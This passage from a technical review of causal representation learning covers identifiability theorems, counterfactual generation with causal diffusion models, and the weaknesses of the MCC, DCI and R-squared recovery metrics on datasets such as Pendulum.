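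Ng and colleagues describe the remaining ambiguity using surrounding parents, which are direct causes of a factor that also directly cause all of its effects. In a chain $z_1\to z_2\to z_3$, the latent for $z_2$ cannot contain $z_1$, because $z_3$ would then need an extra arrow from $z_1$ to undo the mixing. The latent for $z_3$ can contain $z_2$, because $z_3$ has no effects that would reveal the mixing. In Pendulum, the angle and the light would be recovered without mixing, but each shadow latent could still contain both factors.

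Their theorem reaches this level of recovery under much looser conditions than the others. The interventions can be soft or perfect, can affect several factors at once and can have unknown targets, and the decoder can be any smooth invertible function. But the noise must be Gaussian and added to each mechanism, possibly scaled by the causes. If the noise is unscaled, the log-density is quadratic in any factor that has no effects, with a constant coefficient on the square, so some third derivatives are zero for that factor. The method uses this to find a factor at the end of the graph, determines its arrows and repeats the search on the rest. Earlier work used second derivatives, which can identify related factors but not always the direction of the arrows.

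The looser conditions require many environments. Ng and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of 26 for Pendulum's four-factor graph. Their main simulations used three factors, and the results matched the theory, including its prediction that the last factor in a chain would be mixed with its cause.

Knowing the graph doesn't remove this ambiguity. Liang and colleagues (2023) introduced causal component analysis, in which the graph is known and only the factors and mechanisms must be recovered. In a two-factor model, replacing $z_2$ with $z_1+z_2$ leaves the arrow from $z_1$ to $z_2$ in place, so soft interventions still can't rule out the mixture. Perfect interventions can, by the second step of Brehmer and colleagues' proof. A known graph does help with estimation. In *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026) use the graph and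 the known intervention targets to share information between environments when the measurements are noisy. On synthetic and partly synthetic single-cell data, their estimates were more accurate than those of the methods they compared with.

### Fewer environments, discrete factors and blocks

Using one environment per factor becomes impractical when there are many factors. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) reduce the number of environments in *Beyond identifiability* by intervening on several factors at once. For any two factors, some environment must target the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Six environments are enough for 20 factors, because there are 20 ways to choose three environments out of six, and each factor can be targeted in a different set of three. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of factors, which is the best possible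 rate even when the factors can be observed directly.

Their method works for linear mechanisms and a linear decoder without measurement noise, where each factor contributes one direction to the data. An intervention holds its targets constant, so their directions disappear from that batch. A factor's direction is the only one shared by all the batches in which that factor is not held constant. The method first works out the unknown targets from how the batches' sets of directions overlap, then recovers the decoder and the graph. Recovering the graph also requires two batches without interventions, between which the noise variance changes by a different ratio for each factor.

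Lee and colleagues also prove how quickly the errors shrink as data increases, which most work in this area does not. With $n$ observations, the decoder's error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The only earlier bound they know of, for single-factor interventions, falls as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it would take 16 times as much. The analysis doesn't yet extend to the nonlinear decoders needed for images.

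Discrete factors, which caused trouble for Brehmer and colleagues' model, can sometimes be easier to identify. In *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) prove that yes-or-no factors can be identifiable up to relabelling from a single batch of data, without interventions or labels. Rotating yes-or-no factors by 45 degrees doesn't give yes-or-no factors, so rotation doesn't produce the usual rival models. Their model also requires sparse links between factors and observations. This suits educational assessment, one of their applications, when each exam question tests only a few skills. Their estimator recovers the graph only up to its Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences, so the direction of some links can remain unknown.

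When the available interventions can't separate every factor, a learner may still be able to recover a group of them. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (*Block Disentanglement in CRL*, 2026) define the active block as all the factors that at least one intervention targets. They require that no factor outside the block causes one inside it, and that the environments together change the distribution in as many independent directions as the block has factors. The targets can be unknown and the interventions soft. The learner then recovers the block without mixing in factors from outside it, though the factors inside may remain mixed with each other. In Pendulum, the angle and the light could form such a block if interventions target both, but the shadow alone could not, because its causes lie outside the block.

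Acartürk and colleagues also tried the method on estimating a simulated robot's pose from images, where successive frames depend on each other and the number of factors is uncertain. The method kept much of the information about the active block even though the data violated several assumptions. Such methods have performed worse on a real optical system.

| Source | Data | Main assumptions | What is identifiable |
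|---|---|---|---|
| Locatello and colleagues | Pairs that share some factors | Independent factors; known number of changes | Each factor, up to an invertible change |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Pairs before and after an intervention, with shared noise | Perfect interventions on every factor; real-valued factors | Each factor, up to an invertible change; graph |
| Squires and colleagues | One batch per factor | Perfect interventions; linear mechanisms and decoder | Each factor, up to scale; graph |
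| Buchholz and colleagues | One batch per factor | Perfect interventions; linear mechanisms, nonlinear decoder | Each factor, up to scale; graph |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Two batches per factor | Perfect interventions; known which batches share a target | Each factor, up to an invertible change; graph |
| Ng and colleagues | Many batches, any targets | Gaussian noise; enough variation between batches | Each factor, possibly mixed with surrounding parents; graph |
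| Lee and colleagues | Logarithmically many batches | Linear and noiseless; targets held constant | Each factor, up to scale; graph |
| Zhang and colleagues | One batch, no interventions | Discrete factors; sparse links to observations | Each factor, up to relabelling; graph |
| Acartürk and colleagues | Batches that cover part of the graph | No causes from outside the block | The block as a whole |

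### Control over the system or someone to name the factors

Learning from before-and-after pairs or interventions requires someone who can change the system instead of an annotator who can label it. This suits a robot, a simulator or a dish of cells. Wu and colleagues suggest that the factors behind single-cell measurements might be groups of genes that act together. Nobody can label these groups by looking at a cell, but laboratories can routinely perturb genes. The approach is impossible for CelebA because, although an annotator can mark a face as young, nobody can change the person's age and take the photograph again.

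A labeled factor is whatever the annotators chose to measure, whereas a factor identified from interventions is a quantity that can be changed separately from the others. If every experiment moved the pendulum and the light together, the data might be enough to identify the two only as a block, not as separate factors.

Labels don't show which way causation runs, so DEAR needs an ordering. Interventions can reveal the direction of causation, but not which name belongs to which factor. A few labelled pictures would usually be enough to choose among the 24 ways of matching four recovered factors to four names. A few interventions could likewise help a method that has labels. For example, a batch in which someone sets the shadow's length independently of the pendulum's angle would reveal the flaw in the rival to ICM-VAE, because its length latent would still vary with the angle.

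## What recovered factors leave open: the causal graph and counterfactuals

Even when the labels are enough to make every latent equal its factor, the model can still have an arrow backwards in the causal graph, and it will then predict the wrong result when someone intervenes. A model that predicts the result of every intervention correctly can still be wrong about what would have happened in one particular picture if a factor had been different.

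### One distribution, two arrows

Consider again two standard Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.8. Either factor could be the cause:

- $\xi_1$ causes $\xi_2$: $\;\xi_1:=\epsilon_1$ and $\xi_2:=0.8\,\xi_1+0.6\,\epsilon_2$.
- $\xi_2$ causes $\xi_1$: $\;\xi_2:=\epsilon_2$ and $\xi_1:=0.8\,\xi_2+0.6\,\epsilon_1$.

The means, variances and correlation fully describe a Gaussian pair, and they are the same in both models, so more pictures or labels can't distinguish the two. But the intervention do($\xi_1=1$) has different effects in the two models. The mean of $\xi_2$ moves to 0.8 if $\xi_1$ is the cause, but stays at 0 if $\xi_2$ is the cause, because then $\xi_1$ has no effect on $\xi_2$.

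With more than two factors, patterns of independence can settle the direction of some arrows, which they can't do for a lone pair such as smiling and an open mouth. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, note that observational data identify a graph only up to its Markov equivalence class. In Pendulum, at least in the version with some noise in the shadow, the pendulum's angle and the light's position are independent overall but become dependent among pictures with the same shadow length, because a change in one has to make up for a change in the other. If there are no hidden common causes, only arrows that point into the shadow produce this pattern, so the data determine all four arrows.

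### What can orient an arrow

If the user assumes that $\xi_1$ comes first in the causal ordering, only one of the two models remains, even if that assumption is wrong.

An intervention can show whether $\xi_1$ affects $\xi_2$. When $\xi_1$ is set to 1 many times, $\xi_2$ averages 0.8 if there is an effect and 0 if there is none. The theorems on interventional data generalise this to whole graphs.

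Non-Gaussian noise can also help determine the arrow's direction. Let $\xi_1$ and $\epsilon$ each be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of each other, and let $\xi_2:=0.8\,\xi_1+0.6\,\epsilon$. The correlation is still 0.8. Predicting $\xi_2$ as $0.8\,\xi_1$ leaves an error of $\pm0.6$, whatever the value of $\xi_1$. Predicting $\xi_1$ as $0.8\,\xi_2$ leaves an error of size 0.12 when $\xi_2$ is $\pm1.4$, but 0.84 when it is $\pm0.2$. The size of this second error depends on $\xi_2$, the supposed cause, so it can't be independent noise, and a linear model with the arrow reversed doesn't fit.

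We can infer the arrow's direction from the joint distribution of $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ only if the model restricts how noise enters. If a mechanism can be any function of the causes and the noise, every joint distribution fits both directions. For example, to make $\xi_2$ the cause, we can draw $\xi_2$ first and then use the noise to pick a percentile of $\xi_1$'s distribution given $\xi_2$. The restriction must also still hold after each variable is separately transformed by an invertible nonlinear function, because a disentangled latent may be such a function of its factor.

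DEAR's prior restricts the causal model, but not enough to determine which of two factors causes the other. Undoing the change of scale it applies to each latent gives a Gaussian pair, which either causal direction always fits. ICM-VAE takes the graph as given, but its flow, with nonlinear mechanisms, could in principle do better. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues mention an earlier method that learns graphs from observations with flows of this kind, provided there are no hidden common causes.

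### Hidden common causes

If there may be a hidden common cause, a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with an effect of any size or sign. Suppose $\xi_2:=-0.5\,\xi_1+e$, where a hidden variable influences both $\xi_1$ and $e$, giving $e$ a variance of 2.05 and a covariance of 1.3 with $\xi_1$. Then $\xi_2$ still has variance 1 and the correlation is still 0.8, but raising $\xi_1$ by 1 lowers $\xi_2$ by 0.5. Knowing that $\xi_1$ comes first in the causal order doesn't rule this out. In Pendulum, the pattern of independence would no longer establish the arrow between the angle and the shadow's length, because a hidden common cause of the two, in place of the arrow, would leave the same pattern.

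One response is to ask the user for labels of the common cause. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *C-Disentanglement*, do this for factors that never cause one another, the setting that Suter and colleagues also studied. Their example is a set of fruit pictures. The type of fruit influences colour, shape and size, so the three are correlated, but changing an apple's colour wouldn't change its shape. If a label set $C$ contains every true common cause, the effect of an intervention follows from the data:

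$$P(z_2\mid \mathrm{do}(z_1))=\sum_{c}P(z_2\mid z_1,c)\,P(c).$$

The formula measures how $z_2$ varies with $z_1$ within each group, then averages over the groups. Within a group of apples, colour and shape are independent, so the formula correctly gives no effect.

The formula can give wrong answers when labels are coarse. In the earlier model, a Gaussian variable $c$ influences both factors, which have a correlation of 0.8 but no effect on each other. If the label records only whether $c$ is positive or negative, the factors still have a correlation of 0.59 within each group. A linear regression within the groups would predict that setting $\xi_1$ to 1 moves the mean of $\xi_2$ to 0.59, which is closer than 0.8 to the true value of 0 but still wrong. Liu and colleagues require $C$ to be discrete and leave continuous common causes to future work.

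They also state that extra labels do no harm as long as the labels aren't effects of the latents, which isn't quite right. Suppose that sunlight affects a fruit's colour, soil affects its size, and sunlight and soil are independent. A label for award-winning farms may depend on both sunlight and soil. Among farms without an award, poor soil may go with good sunlight, so colour and size become correlated, although they aren't correlated across all farms.

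cdVAE requires the latents to be independent with variance 1 within each group, but lets their means differ between groups. The latents can therefore be correlated across the whole data set. However, cdVAE has the same weakness as the iVAE when only the means vary, because rotated latents are still independent with variance 1 within each group. So even a perfect label set doesn't guarantee that cdVAE separates the factors.

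The labels helped in practice. Liu and colleagues trained shape classifiers on Shapes3D images, half of which followed a rule linking colour to shape, and tested them on images without the rule. Accuracy was 79 percent without group labels, 84.5 percent with partial ones and 88 percent with full ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, the latents' dependence on the true factors rose from 21.9 for a plain VAE to 31.9, which is still low. On CelebA, the label standing in for the common cause was whether the person wore glasses, which is hard to see as a common cause of other facial features.

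### The same interventions, different counterfactuals

Now suppose the factors and the graph are right, and the model predicts every intervention correctly. Let $X$ be a drug that doctors give at random, $Y$ recovery, and $U$ a fair coin that stands for everything else about the patient. Compare $Y:=U$ with $Y:=X \text{ xor } U$, where xor gives 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

| | $Y:=U$ | $Y:=X\text{ xor }U$ |
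|---|---|---|
| Recovery without the drug | 50% | 50% |
| Recovery with the drug | 50% | 50% |
| A patient recovered without the drug. With it, they would have... | recovered | not recovered |

The drug has no effect on any patient if $Y:=U$, but it cures half of them and harms the other half if $Y:=X\text{ xor }U$. A randomised trial of any size gives the same results under both models. Telling them apart requires observing the same patient with and without the drug while $U$ stays the same, as in Brehmer and colleagues' pairs.

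### When the data do settle a counterfactual

A restriction on the mechanisms can close the gap. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues study mechanisms $V:=f(X,U)$, where $X$ stands for the direct causes of $V$ and each value of the noise $U$ gives a different value of $V$ once $X$ is fixed. They prove that the observed distribution determines every counterfactual about a single-number variable $V$ if two conditions hold:

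- The noise is independent of the direct causes.
- $V$ always increases with the noise, or always decreases with it, whatever the values of the causes.

The proof works by matching percentiles. Suppose $\xi_1$ causes $\xi_2$ in the Gaussian example, and a picture has factors $(1,\,1.4)$. What would $\xi_2$ have been if $\xi_1$ had been 0?

1. When $\xi_1=1$, $\xi_2$ has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6. The observed 1.4 is one standard deviation above the mean, at the 84th percentile.
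2. Because $\xi_2$ increases with its noise, the noise must also be at its 84th percentile.
3. The noise is independent of $\xi_1$, so changing $\xi_1$ leaves it there.
4. When $\xi_1=0$, the 84th percentile of $\xi_2$ is 0.6, which is the answer.

If $F_x$ is the cumulative distribution function of $V$ given $X=x$, the general formula is $v'=F_{x'}^{-1}(F_x(v))$, which uses only quantities we can estimate from observations. The noise distribution doesn't matter, because any continuous noise can be re-expressed as Gaussian without changing the answer.

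In the coin example, $Y:=X\text{ xor }U$ fails the second condition because it increases with $U$ when $X=0$ and decreases with $U$ when $X=1$. The theorem therefore gives $Y:=U$, but only because its assumptions rule out the alternative. In the drug example, this means assuming that the drug never helps one patient while harming another, which the usual kind of trial cannot check.

Sometimes knowledge of the mechanism justifies the assumption. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues apply their method to video streaming, where the cause is the chosen bitrate, the noise is the capacity of the network link and the effect is the speed achieved. At any bitrate, more capacity means more speed. Their simulator can replay the same session with a different bitrate, so they could check the counterfactuals. When the data came from randomly chosen bitrates, their method's squared error was 4 percent as large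 as that of a standard simulator that ignores the effect of bitrate on speed.

### Why ICM-VAE's flow fits, and what it assumes

ICM-VAE's flow multiplies each noise term by an exponential, which is always positive, and then shifts it, so the latent increases with its noise whatever values its causes take. This is the location-scale form that Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues list as a special case of their models. Applying an invertible continuous function to a latent keeps this relationship monotonic, because such a function of one variable is either increasing everywhere or decreasing everywhere.

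The theorem therefore applies to ICM-VAE's latents, but only under assumptions that ICM-VAE can't verify:

- The graph must be right. If $\xi_2$ had been the cause in the example, the answer would have been 1.4 instead of 0.6.
- The true mechanism must be monotone too. The model can fit data from $z_2:=\mathrm{sign}(z_1)\,\epsilon$ perfectly and get half of its counterfactuals wrong.
- Each factor's noise must be independent of its causes, which rules out hidden common causes.
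- Each latent must be a single number. In the published experiments each factor had four coordinates, and Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend monotonicity to several dimensions.
- The flow must fit the conditional distributions, including their shape.

The last assumption fails in CausalCircuit, where the red light's brightness has a skewed distribution. With no button pressed, turning the blue light from off to full brightness raises the red light's average from 0.2 to 0.8 and reverses the skew, but leaves the standard deviation at 0.163. Suppose the red light is at 0.5 with the blue light off. Matching percentiles in the true distributions gives a counterfactual brightness of 0.98 with the blue light fully on. A Gaussian flow that matched both averages and standard deviations would add 0.6 and return 1.1, which exceeds the maximum brightness of 1.

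Monotonicity doesn't detect entanglement. The rival length latent that undermined the ICM-VAE theorem, $z_3+z_1$, also increases with its noise.

### From single factors to whole pictures

Describing the noise in a face takes far more than one number per factor, because hair, skin and background all vary, and a counterfactual picture should keep them unchanged. For example, suppose two independent Gaussian numbers describe everything about a face except whether it has glasses. One model uses these numbers in the same way with and without glasses. Another rotates the pair by 90 degrees whenever the person wears glasses. Rotation leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so both models generate the same distribution of photographs, both with and without glasses. But when the second model adds glasses to a picture of a particular person, the rotation changes the other features too, so the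 new picture shows a different person.

Separate photographs can't rule out the rotation. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove a result for noise with several dimensions, but it requires an observed variable that accounts for all the dependence between the noise and the causes. This variable must also shift the noise's distribution in enough different ways, much like the iVAE's auxiliary variable. It must take at least one more value than the noise has dimensions, which means three values for two dimensions and many more for a photograph. In their test, the noise was the shape of an ellipse and the cause was an angle. Given one point, their model could draw the rest of the ellipse, while models that ignored the causal structure could not.

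### Causal diffusion autoencoders

Image generators meant to produce counterfactuals must therefore work out how the labelled factors would change and keep the rest of the picture the same. Many recent ones use diffusion models. Training adds Gaussian noise to a picture in small steps until almost nothing of it remains, and a network learns to predict the noise at each step. Running the steps backwards turns noise into a picture. In a deterministic version, each picture has its own noise map, and running the steps backwards from that map reproduces the picture.

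*Causal Diffusion Autoencoders* (Komanduri, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) combines this with a causal model of the latents. Its encoder maps an image to noise terms, and small networks turn these into latents following a known causal graph. A diffusion decoder then generates the image from the latents and a noise map. As in CausalVAE, a prior ties each latent to its own label. The model computes counterfactuals by the usual steps of abduction, action and prediction.

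The model scored 0.999 on DCI disentanglement for both Pendulum and CausalCircuit, while CausalVAE scored about 0.89. On MorphoMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which a stroke's thickness influences its brightness, the model scored 0.993 and CausalVAE scored 0.784.

Komanduri and colleagues also trained with fewer labels. Labelled pictures train the full model, while unlabelled ones train the same decoder to remove noise without any latents. With 80 percent of the MorphoMNIST pictures unlabelled, disentanglement was 0.996, no worse than with all the labels. That still left about 12,000 labelled pictures, out of 60,000, for learning only two factors. DEAR used only 162 labelled faces, though it was less accurate. The unlabelled pictures also don't appear to train the encoder, since the decoder doesn't use the latents when it processes them.

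This version lets users blend the decoder's predictions with and without the latents. At a weight of 0.2 the intervention had almost no visible effect, and at 1 it had its full effect. Komanduri and colleagues interpret the weight as the strength of the intervention and the results as a range of counterfactuals. But a structural causal model gives only one answer for a given intervention and set of noise values, so if a digit should have thickness 4 and comes out at 2.5, the intervention has failed rather than been applied more weakly.

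MorphoMNIST is a fair test for the factors because the theorem applies to it. At any given thickness, a digit's brightness is an increasing function of Gaussian noise. For example, a digit with thickness 2.5 and brightness 183 would have had brightness 136 if its thickness had been 2. When the researchers changed the thickness, the model's average error for brightness was 0.50 on their scale, compared with 0.79 for a similar diffusion model without causal links.

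Pendulum is a weaker test of counterfactuals than it seems, because its shadows have no noise. A model that learns the formula for the shadow gets every counterfactual right without inferring anything about the particular picture. On Pendulum, the model was also better at leaving a factor alone than at setting it to the requested value. The error for the light's position was 0.43 after an intervention on the light, but at most 0.06 after interventions on other factors. The other three factors showed the same pattern.

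If labels identify the factors and the graph is right, this model's counterfactuals for single-number factors are identifiable, because the noise enters additively. That result doesn't cover the model's latents for Pendulum, which use 512 numbers for four factors. The parts of a counterfactual image that the factors don't determine are only plausible. The text describes a deterministic encoding of the original image into a noise map, but the published algorithm draws a random noise map that retains almost nothing of the original, so any detail missing from the latents is generated anew.

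### Semantic abduction

Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, focus on preserving the parts of an image that an edit should not change. They split the image's noise into two parts. The first is a noise map, computed by running the diffusion steps in reverse, that records layout and fine detail. The second is a "semantic" code for high-level features such as facial structure. A separate encoder produces this code, and it stays fixed during the edit.

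The semantic code is not identifiable because its prior is a fixed Gaussian, as in an ordinary VAE. Different codes can explain the data equally well but give different counterfactuals for the same intervention, as in the 90-degree rotation example.

The user controls how much of the original face is preserved through a setting called guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the requested attributes. The table shows results for adding or removing glasses in celebrity photographs. The accuracy column is a classifier's F1 score for glasses, and the distance column measures how different the edited face looks from the model's reconstruction of the original.

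| Version | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Noise map only, no guidance | 94.1 | 0.119 |
| Noise map only, guidance of 3 | 99.3 | 0.197 |
| With semantic code, no guidance | 93.3 | 0.077 |

Neither column shows which face is correct. In an extreme case, an older diffusion method that Rasal and colleagues tested on digits preserved the originals well but, when used to change one digit into another, produced the correct digit only 17 percent of the time.

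The researchers supplied most of the causal part of the face experiments themselves. Their graph has an arrow from smiling to an open mouth, but they simulated interventions on smiling by setting both attributes to the same value. Everyone who smiles therefore opens their mouth, whereas in a real counterfactual, whether the mouth opens would depend on the person. Early versions also removed hair or glasses when changing a smile, which the researchers attributed to spurious correlations. To stop this, they added labels for gender, lipstick, baldness and hats. C-Disentanglement uses the same remedy, which works only for common causes that someone has thought to label.

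### Filling in missing labels

Medical records often lack some labels for some patients. Ibrahim, Warr and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Deep Causal Generative Models*, use the causal relations between variables to infer the missing values, then generate counterfactual images as usual. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) compares this model with versions that have two-way links or no graph. According to that paper, the user specifies the original model's graph, normalizing flows learn the mechanisms, and an extra output of the image encoder predicts missing values.

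A filled-in label is good enough for a counterfactual only if the image reveals the noise, the part of the factor that its causes don't determine. In the Gaussian example, suppose that $\xi_1=1$ and the label for $\xi_2$ is missing. The best guess from $\xi_1$ alone is 0.8, which implies that the noise is zero and that $\xi_2$ would have been 0 had $\xi_1$ been 0. If the true value of $\xi_2$ was 1.4, the noise was 0.6, so $\xi_2$ would have been 0.6.

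Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, use the model to test classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They generate 16 versions of each X-ray, covering both sexes and eight ages, and see how the classifier's output changes. They specify the causal graph themselves, with sex, age, race, lung size and the disease as causes of the image. When they change the sex, they hold lung size fixed even though sex affects it, so this edit is closer to a latent traversal than to a counterfactual.

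Even a classifier without deliberate bias had an average loss of 0.59 on the generated images, compared with 0.44 on the originals. The increase may reflect both real sensitivity to age and sex and errors in the generated X-rays. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements depend on the generator's realism and causal validity, and recommend validating the generator separately.

### A graph from a pretrained model

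All these generators need a graph and a list of factors. Komanduri and Wu (2026), in *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling*, get both from a pretrained vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Both researchers also worked on ICM-VAE, but this framework has no labels, no learned latents and no training. For each picture, it works as follows:

1. The vision-language model names five concepts, such as age or hair colour, adds two or three more that would change if these did, and draws arrows between them.
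2. It proposes an intervention and writes down the new value of every concept that would change as a result.
3. Stable Diffusion XL, a pretrained image generator, edits the picture to match, and masks limit the edit to the relevant regions.

In one example, changing the weather from rain to sunshine also dries the person's hair.

Nothing here is identified in the sense of the earlier theorems. Komanduri and Wu describe the graphs as plausible and say that their causal model contains concepts and relationships but no mechanisms. They rely on a conjecture that large pretrained models learn causal facts from their training data without learning the physical mechanisms. Without mechanisms, a concept has no noise term, so the answer to whether this particular person's mouth would have opened is only the language model's estimate of what is typical. Each picture also gets its own graph, and nothing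 ensures that the graphs for two similar pictures agree.

The evaluation doesn't test the causal claims either. On 150 images, a vision-language model checked whether each edited image showed the values that the pipeline had predicted. The framework scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 and 0.71 for two standard editing methods, and it changed the images less. A high score means that the edited images matched the predictions. If the vision-language model had supplied a false causal link, such as sunshine causing baldness, an image showing the predicted baldness would still have counted as a success.

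A pretrained model might still be a reasonable source for the ordering that DEAR needs, since Shen and colleagues also based their CelebA graph on common knowledge.

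## Measuring whether the factors were recovered

Researchers usually check recovery on simulated images, where they know the true factors, and report a single score between 0 and 1. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 conference papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA from 2020 to 2025. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) appeared in 25 of them, R-squared in nine, and DCI, the score ICM-VAE's developers chose, in two. All three scores can be high for entangled latents or low for disentangled ones, and causal links between the factors make such errors more likely.

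### Four scores and a worked example

MCC starts from the correlation between every factor and every latent, ignoring signs. It then matches factors with latents one to one so that the average correlation is as high as possible:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\max_{\pi}\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big|\mathrm{corr}(\xi_j,\hat z_{\pi(j)})\big|.$$

Here $d$ is the number of factors, $\hat z$ are the learned latents and $\pi$ is a matching. The usual version uses Pearson correlation, which reaches 1 only if the relationship is linear. The Spearman version uses ranks, so any increasing or decreasing function of the factor scores 1.

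R-squared measures how well a regression, often called a probe, predicts each factor from all the latents together. It is the share of the factor's variance that the predictions explain on held-out data, averaged over the factors.

DCI also trains a predictor for each factor, but it looks at which latents the predictor relies on. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of latent $i$ for predicting factor $j$. Dividing each latent's importances by their sum gives shares $p_{ij}$, and the latent's disentanglement score is

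$$D_i=1-\frac{H(p_{i1},\dots,p_{id})}{\log d},$$

where $H$ is the entropy. A latent that matters for only one factor scores 1, and one that matters equally for all of them scores 0. The overall score is an average in which latents with more total importance count for more. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's importances across the latents, and informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

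Suppose the factors are two independent standard Gaussians and the latents mix them:

$$\hat z_1=\xi_1+0.5\,\xi_2,\qquad \hat z_2=0.5\,\xi_1+\xi_2.$$

Each latent has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1.25}=0.894$ with its own factor and 0.447 with the other, so MCC is 0.894. For DCI, a linear regression recovers the first factor exactly as $1.33\,\hat z_1-0.67\,\hat z_2$, and the second with the coefficients swapped. If importance is measured by coefficient size, each latent has two thirds of its importance for one factor and one third for the other. The entropy of those shares is 0.918 bits out of a maximum of 1, so the disentanglement score is only 0.08.

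The table compares these latents with two disentangled alternatives. R-squared and DCI both use a linear regression and independent factors.

| Latents | MCC, independent factors | MCC, correlation of 0.8 | DCI disentanglement | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The factors, rescaled | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The cube of each factor | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| The mixture | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

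The cubes are disentangled, because each is an invertible function of one factor, yet the mixture scores higher on both MCC and R-squared. Using rank correlations for MCC and a nonlinear regression for R-squared would raise the cubes' scores to 1. But no regression would lower the mixture's R-squared, because R-squared measures only whether the latents together contain the information about the factors. Komanduri and colleagues justify using DCI partly on the grounds that it correlates highly with MCC. That may often be true of trained models, but in this example one of the two scores is close to its maximum and the other is close to zero.

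Suter and colleagues proposed the interventional robustness score, which measures how stable a latent is. One fixes the factor that the latent should match, varies the others, and records the largest shift in the latent's average value. The score is 1 minus the ratio of this shift to the largest shift when every factor can vary. If the factors above ranged from −1 to 1, the first mixed latent could shift by 0.5 with its own factor fixed and by 1.5 with no factor fixed, for a score of 0.67.

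### How the scores fail on latents built by hand

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores without training any models. They drew factors at random, computed latents from them with a formula they chose, and scored the latents. They therefore knew exactly how entangled the latents were, and poor training could not explain a wrong score.

The most important test for causal models varied the correlation between factors while keeping each latent the same function of them. Joshi and colleagues prove that, for latents that mix two factors, MCC approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1 or −1. In the example above, it rises from 0.894 to 0.978 at a correlation of 0.8, and to 0.994 at 0.95. When two factors are nearly identical, any mixture of them correlates almost perfectly with both. Even two identical latents, each equal to $\xi_1+\xi_2$, score 0.95 at a correlation of 0.8, although nobody could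 recover two factors from them.

DCI has the opposite problem of penalizing mixing too heavily. With ten factors, its disentanglement score fell almost to zero under any substantial mixing, although the latents still contained all the information. A low score therefore doesn't distinguish latents that a linear regression could easily unmix from latents that are useless. Small amounts of mixing also lower the score sharply. If each latent in the example contained a tenth of the other factor instead of half, the score would be 0.56, while MCC would be 0.995.

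DCI can miss the same mixing when there are surplus latents. A linear mixture scored about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many latents as factors and about 0.80 with ten times as many, though every latent was still a mixture. This is probably because the predictor has more chance of finding latents that happen to depend mainly on one factor. MCC scores too low when several latents together represent one factor, such as an angle's sine and cosine, because it matches each factor with a single latent. Its score fell from about 0.85 with two latents per factor to 0.65 with ten, although the factors were fully recoverable.

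A score may not fall when the latents lose factors. MCC stayed at 1 when the latents represented only one factor out of ten, because it averaged over only the matched pairs. Joshi and colleagues also prove that DCI's disentanglement and completeness tend to 1 in this situation. No latent helps to predict a lost factor, so the factor has no importance and drops out of the average. Their summary figure shows a perfect DCI score after the loss of nine factors, but they describe the score declining steadily in another experiment. The predictor may explain the difference, because some software rescales each factor's importances to add up to 1. This would give a lost factor full weight even though its predictor had fitted only noise.

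DCI's informativeness would reveal a lost factor, since the prediction error would be large. But this is the score that the ICM-VAE paper omits.

Finally, when samples are few, random latents can appear to have recovered the factors. MCC picks the best match for each factor, and with many latents and few samples, some latent will match by chance. Joshi and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.83 for random latents when there were half as many latents as samples. Their approximate formula, $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$ for $m$ latents and $n$ samples, gives only 0.48. They attribute the difference to the formula's inaccuracy in small samples, but it is large enough that the exact figure may depend on their set-up. They consider MCC unreliable when there is more than one latent for every ten samples, and 64 latents with 500 labelled pictures already exceeds that limit. R-squared stayed near zero because random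 latents don't help to predict held-out data.

Joshi and colleagues recommend R-squared for correlated factors. It is the steadiest of the three scores, but it can't show that the latents are separate, which is what disentanglement means. They also suggest scoring random latents as a baseline, and reporting several scores when there are more latents than factors.

Some of these problems matter little for ICM-VAE's near-perfect DCI scores. The model has 16 latent coordinates and was tested on at least 1,000 pictures, so chance matches are unlikely. Using four coordinates per factor could have inflated the scores of models that mix factors, but this would have raised the weaker baselines' scores more than ICM-VAE's. The causal diffusion autoencoder's score of 0.999 on Pendulum is harder to judge because that model has 512 latent coordinates for four factors.

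### Pendulum's four factors have two degrees of freedom

The most common causal test set has a problem of its own. The appendix to the ICM-VAE paper gives the equations behind the Pendulum pictures. With $\theta$ for the pendulum's angle and $\varphi$ for the angle that sets the light's position, they simplify to

$$\text{length}=\max\Big(3,\ \Big|\frac{9.5\cos\theta}{\tan\varphi}+9.5\sin\theta\Big|\Big),$$

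$$\text{position}=\frac{4.75\cos\theta-11}{\tan\varphi}+10+4.75\sin\theta.$$

Neither equation has a noise term, so the four labelled factors have only two degrees of freedom. For example, if the pendulum hangs straight down and $\varphi$ is 60 degrees, the shadow always has length 5.5 and position 6.4. Joshi and colleagues give the similar example of voltage, current, resistance and temperature in a circuit, where two physical laws leave only two of the four free to vary.

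The minimum length of 3 removes variation from the length label. Without it, the formula would give a length below 3 for about 39 percent of combinations of $\theta$ and $\varphi$ over the ranges in the appendix, so the label is exactly 3 in roughly that share of pictures.

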